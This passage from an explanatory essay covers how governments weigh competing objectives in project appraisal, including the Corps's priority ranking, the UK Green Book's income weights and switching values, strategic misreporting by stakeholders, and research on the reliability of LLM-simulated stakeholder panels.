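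Officials then added a priority of their own in February 2026, when the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Army announces 'Building Infrastructure, Not Paperwork' initiative* (2026) promised to direct money to the projects with the greatest national benefits. According to the environmental consultancy ESA's *Building Infrastructure, Not Paperwork Initiative Implementation* (2026), one of the accompanying memos ranks the Corps's work in this order: life safety, nationally significant infrastructure, navigation and supply chains, property protection, ecosystem restoration, state infrastructure and local infrastructure. Read strictly, the list means that no amount of restored wetland can make up for any delay in protecting property. The ranking is at least public, so anyone who thinks restoration belongs higher knows who is responsible.

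These changes show that an administration can set a new governing objective while the agencies keep collecting much the same information. They don't show which method leads to better projects, because nobody applied both sets of rules to the same proposals and compared the results.

### The British Treasury's compromise

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance that British government departments must follow for significant spending, tells analysts to put a price on effects where they can. But it defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also covers unpriced effects, how well the option meets its objectives, the impact on public finances, risk, and who gains and loses.

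The updated Green Book forbids judging value for money by a minimum benefit-cost ratio. A proposal with a ratio below one may still be worth approving, although a low ratio requires rigorous scrutiny. Critics had complained that the old approach favoured London and the South East. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the Treasury's review found no conclusive evidence of regional bias in the method itself. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* records that the review did find that decision makers put too much emphasis on the ratio.

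The Treasury recommends a summary table with a row for each option and columns for the priced totals, the unpriced effects, the cost to the public sector and the distribution of effects among groups and places. This resembles an evaluation table with a combined score as one column. Analysts must still name a preferred option, so they don't leave all the weighing to ministers, but a minister who disagrees can see the alternatives and the effects that the priced total omits.

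For effects on rich and poor households, the Treasury supplies a formula:

weight of a group = (national median income / the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. A group with half the national median gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. Suppose a scheme gives £10 million to the poorer group and costs the richer group £15 million. It loses £5 million without weights and gains £18.5 million with them. Analysts must show both results, so the minister can see that the case for the scheme depends on the weights. The exponent comes from international estimates of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises.

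Income weights would not protect wheelchair users with average incomes. The Treasury also tells analysts to show effects on groups protected by the Equality Act 2010, which include disabled people. A British analysis of design A should therefore report how the design affects wheelchair users, but the Treasury does not say how large a loss to them would be too large.

The Treasury has a technique for showing how much unpriced benefits must be worth to justify a decision. Suppose a station upgrade costs £80 million, has priced benefits of £60 million, and gives 1,000 people step-free access that nobody has priced. Anyone who approves it because of the access must think the access is worth at least £20 million, or £20,000 a person. The analyst calculates this figure, which the Treasury calls a switching value, and explains whether it is plausible. The minister still sets the priority, but other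 people can now question the value it implies.

### Judgements inside the total

Analysts can hide a value judgement in an assumption that looks technical. Suppose a dam costs $200 million and brings benefits of $10 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are worth $257 million today, which is more than the cost, but at 7 per cent they are worth $138 million, which is less. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that disputes over this rate are disputes about values, such as how much the welfare of future citizens should count.

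Campaigners understood early that the choice of discount rate can affect the result of an analysis. A passage by Banzhaf, quoted on the blog EconoSpeak (2014), describes how the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, pressed for high discount rates to block development. Environmentalists today often want low rates because the damage from climate change lies far in the future. Both positions can be sincere, but a reader who sees only the final ratio cannot tell that either side has influenced it.

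Even the way an analyst classifies an effect can change the benefit-cost ratio. For a project with benefits of 100, costs of 50 and pollution damage of 20, the ratio is 1.6 if the analyst subtracts the damage from the benefits and 1.43 if the analyst adds it to the costs. The net benefit is 30 either way. The Treasury warns about this ambiguity and tells analysts to explain which treatment they used.

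Correcting for differences in wealth can also mislead. Economists value safety measures by what people would pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death prevented. Rich people can pay more, so analysts usually apply the average to everyone to avoid valuing rich lives above poor ones. In Banzhaf's example of how this can go wrong, the average is $6 million, the rich would pay $8 million and the poor $4 million. Costs and net benefits are in millions of dollars.

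| | First policy: rich | First policy: poor | Second policy: rich | Second policy: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost to the group | 250 | 400 | 600 | 100 |
| Net benefit at the average value | 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Net benefit at the group's own value | 150 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The first policy wins by 250 to 200 at the average value, but both groups do better under the second by their own valuations. The first policy makes the poor pay $300 million more to save 50 more of their lives, when they would rather spend the money on necessities. Banzhaf proposes using each group's own valuation and then adding explicit weights for the poor. He also suggests showing results under a range of weights, including none, so that economists don't make the political choice.

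### Choosing the convenient column

Separate columns give officials a different way to avoid scrutiny. An undominated option has a higher rating in at least one column than any rival with different ratings, so an official who favours it can always name a genuine advantage. Residents rate A highest, wheelchair users rate B highest and shopkeepers rate C highest, so an official could defend any of the three in a press release without saying anything false.

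Interest groups choose columns in the same way. Armstrong (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Benefit-to-Cost Ratio*, writes for the Waterways Council, which lobbies for locks and dams on American rivers. She objects that the Corps's ratio for such projects counts only what shippers save by using barges, and she wants officials to consider national security, energy supply and competitiveness as well. These may be real benefits, but her list of omissions does not include damage to river habitats. The environmental group EDF campaigned for years for the Corps's broader procedures, which count environmental and social benefits. Each group has good reason to expect that the columns it wants to add would help the projects it favours.

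Sometimes an agency does not clearly record a judgement that the law requires. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined projects that the Corps sent to Congress for authorisation from 2020 to 2025. The Corps found that 30 per cent needed a plan to make up for ecological damage. For the others, the law requires a documented finding that no such plan is necessary. The project reports generally had no clearly identifiable finding, so a reader could not easily tell whether the Corps had judged the damage negligible or had failed to consider it. The auditors recommended guidance on recording and justifying these findings, but the Army's civil works office did not agree.

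Stirling thinks pressure is easier to see when advice contains several views, but someone still has to compare the official's reasons with the whole table. A council could make this easier by stating, for each group that prefers another design, why it accepted that group's loss. If it chose design A, it would have to explain why it accepted the wheelchair users' score of 1, as well as citing the residents' score of 8. A formula needs a similar safeguard because an official can change its weights or its cut-off, such as California's line at the top quarter of census tracts.

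### Exaggeration by stakeholders

Stakeholders who know how the council will use their ratings have a reason to misreport them. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the residents can win if they are the only group to exaggerate, as the earlier example showed. If every group gives its favourite 10 and everything else 0, the ratings no longer show how much anyone cares. With population weights, the totals are 6 for A, 3 for C and 1 for B, which are just the groups' shares of the population. With equal weights, the three designs tie, and the city can no longer tell that B was an acceptable compromise for everyone.

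Rules that protect minorities are open to the same tactic. Suppose the city uses the ELECTRE veto at 4 points. Shopkeepers who rate C at 9 can report 4 for each of the other designs instead of their true ratings of 7, 6 and 5. Each of those designs then trails C by 5 points in the shopkeepers' column, so none can outrank it. The city could give the veto only to wheelchair users, but it would have to defend that choice to every other group.

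The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any rule that does not rely on chance and has at least three possible winners either lets one participant dictate the result or sometimes rewards misreporting. A better formula therefore cannot remove the incentive to misreport, though it can make misreporting harder or less rewarding.

Exaggerated ratings do less damage when they are used only to find the Pareto front. A group can keep a bad design on the front by rating it highly. If shopkeepers rated D at 7, for example, B would no longer dominate it. But a group cannot remove a design by lying unless there is an alternative that every other group already rates at least as highly. Residents cannot make A dominate C, because shopkeepers rate C higher than A. Exaggeration mostly adds designs to the front, and the groups then have a reason to exaggerate to whoever makes the final choice.

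With separate columns, a councillor can discount a rating that looks implausible, but she may also discount an honest one. If she expects every group to exaggerate, she may treat the wheelchair users' rating of 1 as a bargaining position, even though they cannot use design A. A group with a severe and genuine complaint then loses credibility because other groups exaggerate.

Tying ratings to something people can check is the best protection under either format. If the city defines 0 as being unable to use the street, it can mark out design A in a car park and ask several wheelchair users to cross it. The residents' claim that B would ruin their mornings is harder to test, but the city can at least measure how much longer their journeys would take.

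## Whether the disagreement shown is real: simulated stakeholder panels

The city has to recruit wheelchair users to test design A in a car park. Recruiting takes time and money, so some decision-support systems use language models to simulate stakeholders instead. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), policy analysts use simulated respondents to gauge how a population might react. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of consultation in urban planning, notes that firms now sell "synthetic audiences" for the same purpose.

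For the street, an analyst might tell three copies of one model to answer as a resident, a shopkeeper and a wheelchair user, and ask each to rate the four designs. The resulting table would look like one from a survey. But all three copies may prefer the same design because they are the same model, which would hide the conflict between the groups before anyone computes a score. The ratings may also differ for reasons unrelated to the groups, such as the order in which the analyst listed the designs, and the council would then be weighing a disagreement that nobody has.

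### Artificial consensus

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) uses *artificial consensus* to mean agreement that comes from the models rather than from the values they are supposed to represent. Copies of one model share training and habits of reasoning, whatever roles the analyst assigns them. Debate adds to the problem because agents (models instructed to play a role) often drop a minority view after reading the majority's arguments. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that agents running a small model drifted towards agreement without being asked to, and more so in seven rounds of debate than in three.

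Whether a panel agrees can also depend on the procedure. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), simulated stakeholders reached full consensus in 9 per cent of debates when a moderator could propose compromises. After the moderator presented a compromise, collected objections and called a vote, the stakeholders rejected it in only 4 of 246 votes.

Sela tested whether using different models would preserve more disagreement. The agents considered two policy questions, each with three options: how to balance keeping families together against children's safety, and how to make city housing affordable. In every deliberation, three agents argued for one option each. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's answers. Each was told to judge by one value, such as security or simplicity. There were 120 deliberations. For each question, 25 used the same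 small model throughout and 35 used a different small model for each evaluator.

If m of the seven evaluators put the most popular option first, Sela's measure of concentration is

c = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

It is 14.3 per cent for a split of 3, 2 and 2, and 100 per cent if all seven agree.

| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration with one model | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| Concentration with different models | 46.1% | 22.9% |
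| Winner with one model | Intensive family support, 25 of 25 | Public housing, 23 of 25 |
| Winner with different models | Intensive family support, 32 of 35 | Rent control 15, public housing 12, deregulation 3, ties 5 |

Replacing the single-model panel with a mixed one lowered the leading option's average from 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven votes on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. A city relying on the single-model panel would have concluded that public housing was the clear favourite. The mixed panel ranked rent control first more often, although the evaluators had the same assigned values.

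Lower concentration does not show that the evaluators represented those values well. Seven evaluators who chose at random would have an average concentration of 28.8 per cent, which is higher than the mixed panel's 22.9 per cent on housing. Three of Sela's evaluators shared an assigned value, security, but behaved differently. On child welfare, one of them consistently voted for established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela counts this as evidence that using different models increases diversity. But some of that diversity then reflects differences between models, which don't correspond to any group of citizens.

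### Weighting evaluators by how well they reason

Sela gave less weight to evaluators that reasoned badly, to correct for poor role-playing. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning without seeing its votes and scored how well the reasoning followed from the assigned value, from 0 to 1. Each evaluator gave 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, and Sela multiplied these points by the reasoning score.

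On child welfare, the weighting reduced concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 per cent. The evaluator for pragmatism ranked intensive family support first in 94 per cent of deliberations, but its reasoning scored 0.59 on average. The evaluator for performance scored 0.91 and ranked that option first in 49 per cent. The weighting therefore reduced the majority's influence.

On housing, concentration rose from 22.9 to 26.6 per cent.

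| Assigned value | Usual first choice | Share of deliberations | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Deregulation | 74% | 0.95 |
| Risk tolerance | Deregulation | 74% | 0.86 |
| Security | Rent control | 67% | 0.72 |
| Pragmatism | Public housing | 91% | 0.63 |
| Simplicity | Rent control | 49% | 0.61 |

The two values with the highest reasoning scores both favoured deregulation, so the weighting strengthened it against the other two options. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 deliberations. Sela recommends publishing the results both with and without the weighting.

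That is sensible, but the weighting is hard to defend when the columns stand for people. Suppose that agents give the street designs the same ratings as the three groups, and that the reasoning scores are 0.9 for the residents' agent, 0.9 for the shopkeepers' and 0.5 for the wheelchair users'. The weighted totals are 14.0 for A, 13.8 for B and 13.7 for C, so A wins, whereas B wins when the groups count equally. Wheelchair users would get a design they rate lower than B because their agent's reasoning scored poorly.

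Sela also listed six pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance, and checked whether both evaluators in each pair had reasoned from their assigned values. If they had, Sela called the result trustworthy, even if they agreed. In the pairs that failed this check, at least one evaluator had strayed from its value, so whether the two agreed meant little. Results were trustworthy for 55.2 per cent of the pairs on child welfare and 44.8 per cent on housing, but only 34.3 per cent of the pairs on each question were trustworthy disagreements.

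The size of the models probably explains part of this. When Sela showed them counter-arguments, they either kept or gave up their position entirely. Larger models may do better, but Sela did not test them as evaluators. A programming quirk also left one value, creativity, without an evaluator of its own, although three of the six pairs included it. A second large model gave reasoning scores similar to Claude's, which makes the scores more reliable but doesn't show that people who hold these values would recognise the reasoning as theirs.

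### Roles that disappear in discussion

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, audited the weights that LLM agents supply for hospital decisions. For an outpatient clinic, one agent represented patients, one the doctor and one the scheduler. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights.

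They then checked whether each agent gave more weight to its own concern than the other two did on average. The patients' agent's concern was waiting, the doctor's was overtime and the scheduler's was idle time. Testing three agents under four sets of clinic conditions gave 12 comparisons.

| | Role difference present | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
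| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Plain averaging moved each agent's ratings 35 per cent of the way towards the group's average in each of three rounds. This shrinks the differences but keeps the agents in order, so its perfect result follows from the arithmetic. In the discussions, the agents lost their roles despite instructions to stay faithful to them and not to move merely to create consensus.

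When the clinic description showed heavy overtime, the spread of the agents' weights roughly doubled during discussion. Yet after this discussion, none of the three agents reliably gave more weight to its own concern than the others did. An analyst who measured only how much the agents disagreed would have thought the panel was working well.

Discussion also changed the schedule that the average weights selected. Under ordinary clinic conditions, the initial weights led to a schedule with 86 minutes of total patient waiting and no idle time or overtime for the doctor, and plain averaging left that schedule in place. After either kind of discussion, the weights led to 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime.

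In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of plans for a hospital's minor injuries unit, where longer opening hours reduce waiting but use more resources. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and the agents picked the same plan both times for only 19 to 61 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model and the role. Some of the inconsistency was chance, because the agents did not always repeat their choice when the order stayed the same, but they mostly favoured whichever plan came first. In separate tests, the smaller of the two models chose a dominated plan 6 times out of 30, always when the better plan came second.

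Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices over order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role. In the other four, weights inferred from the choices might have reflected little more than the layout of the question.

Boresta and colleagues then compared decisions based on average weights with robust ones, which guard against the worst weights in a plausible range. The two methods gave different decisions in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and in 5 of 6 for the emergency department. In one case, the robust plan opened the minor injuries unit for 18 fewer hours a week and lengthened the average wait by about a minute. These results show how much the decisions depend on unreliable weights, but a robust method cannot determine what patients want. For the smaller model's patient and physician roles, the plausible range included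 every possible weight, so the robust plan was the same for both.

### Separating satisfaction from weights

Instead of simulating a panel, some systems ask one model to score an option for everybody at once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, point out that the model must then estimate how satisfied each person would be and decide how much weight to give them, all in a single answer. Nobody sees these weights, and they can change from one answer to the next.

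In one test, a model scored a weekend trip for a photographer, a traveller with limited mobility and a traveller with a tight schedule. Changing only the order in which the text discussed the three travellers raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5. The model gave identical scores to identical texts, so the difference was not random variation between runs.

If the weight on person i shifts by ηᵢ and that person's satisfaction is uᵢ, the score changes by

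η₁u₁ + η₂u₂ + … + ηₙuₙ.

The shifts in weight add up to zero, so they don't change the score of an option that satisfies every group equally. Unstable weights therefore matter most for options that divide people. In the street example, suppose the three groups start with equal weights and 0.1 of the weight then moves from wheelchair users to residents. B stays at 6.0 because every group rates it 6, while A rises from 5.33 to 6.03 and overtakes it.

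Zheng and colleagues fix the weights before a model reads any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. The model then estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately, using only that traveller's profile and the plan. In their illustration, three travellers' satisfaction with a plan is 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72, which hides how badly it serves the first traveller. With weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, it scores 0.55.

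The researchers also trained a travel-planning model on these scores. On their benchmark, this training improved both the group's overall satisfaction and fairness between travellers. Training on three other scoring methods raised satisfaction but lowered fairness.

Fixing the weights would leave most of the instability in place, because shifting weights explained only about 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in scores. Giving more weight to people with more demands also rewards anyone who invents demands. The separation is still worthwhile because it produces a column for each person and a list of weights. A city could publish both, and people could correct their own columns.

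### Models that rarely hesitate

Real stakeholders may be undecided, and a simulated panel can hide this too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with people who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models.

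When given the added option of flipping a coin, people used it in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. In other scenarios, selected because they divide people, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. So besides being too uniform, the models' answers sometimes reversed the majority's preference.

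Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models predicted people's choices better and began to flip coins, but their coin flips were a poor guide to which choices people found hard. More than 60 per cent of these flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

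The main comparison involved models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, so current models may behave differently. Critics also say it is unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an organisation that relies on one model will get those repeated answers. The danger for a council is that a simulated wheelchair user confidently prefers B when many real wheelchair users are torn between B and a version of A with a step-free route to the hospital.

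### Checking the agents against people

The kidney study's researchers could detect these errors because they had human answers to compare with. Sela had none, and Boresta and colleagues state that they checked whether the agents were consistent, not whether they agreed with real patients or staff. Real discussions can also mislead, but the Montreal researchers could see that a joint rating contradicted the disabled participants because they had asked those participants first. Without answers from the people concerned, varied output from a simulated panel is not evidence that the panel represents anyone faithfully.

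Comparing averages is not enough to check a simulated panel. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that simulated averages can resemble human ones even when the variation and the patterns within subgroups differ. An agent could match the residents' average rating of 8 for design A without reproducing the blind residents' rating of 1.

Asking people whether their agents represent them well is not enough. In Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people helped design agents to express their preferences about household energy, and most felt well represented. But when Fell put the same new questions to the people and the agents separately, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more like one another, and more decisive, than the people were. Fell argues that taking part in the design can increase trust while concealing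 such mismatches.

A better test would be to ask agents and stakeholders the same questions independently and compare their answers group by group. Boresta and colleagues recommend comparing the resulting decisions as well as the stated trade-offs. For the street, this means checking whether the agents' ratings lead the city to the same design as those of actual residents, shopkeepers and wheelchair users.

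After doing this, a city has the real ratings for that street, so the agents save work only if they remain accurate on other streets. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), researchers have to establish accuracy for each procedure and each use, and cannot infer it from a model's general ability. Until a city has such evidence, it can use a simulated panel to prepare for interviews, for instance by collecting concerns that the list of objectives may have missed, since a concern invented by an agent would waste only one interview question.
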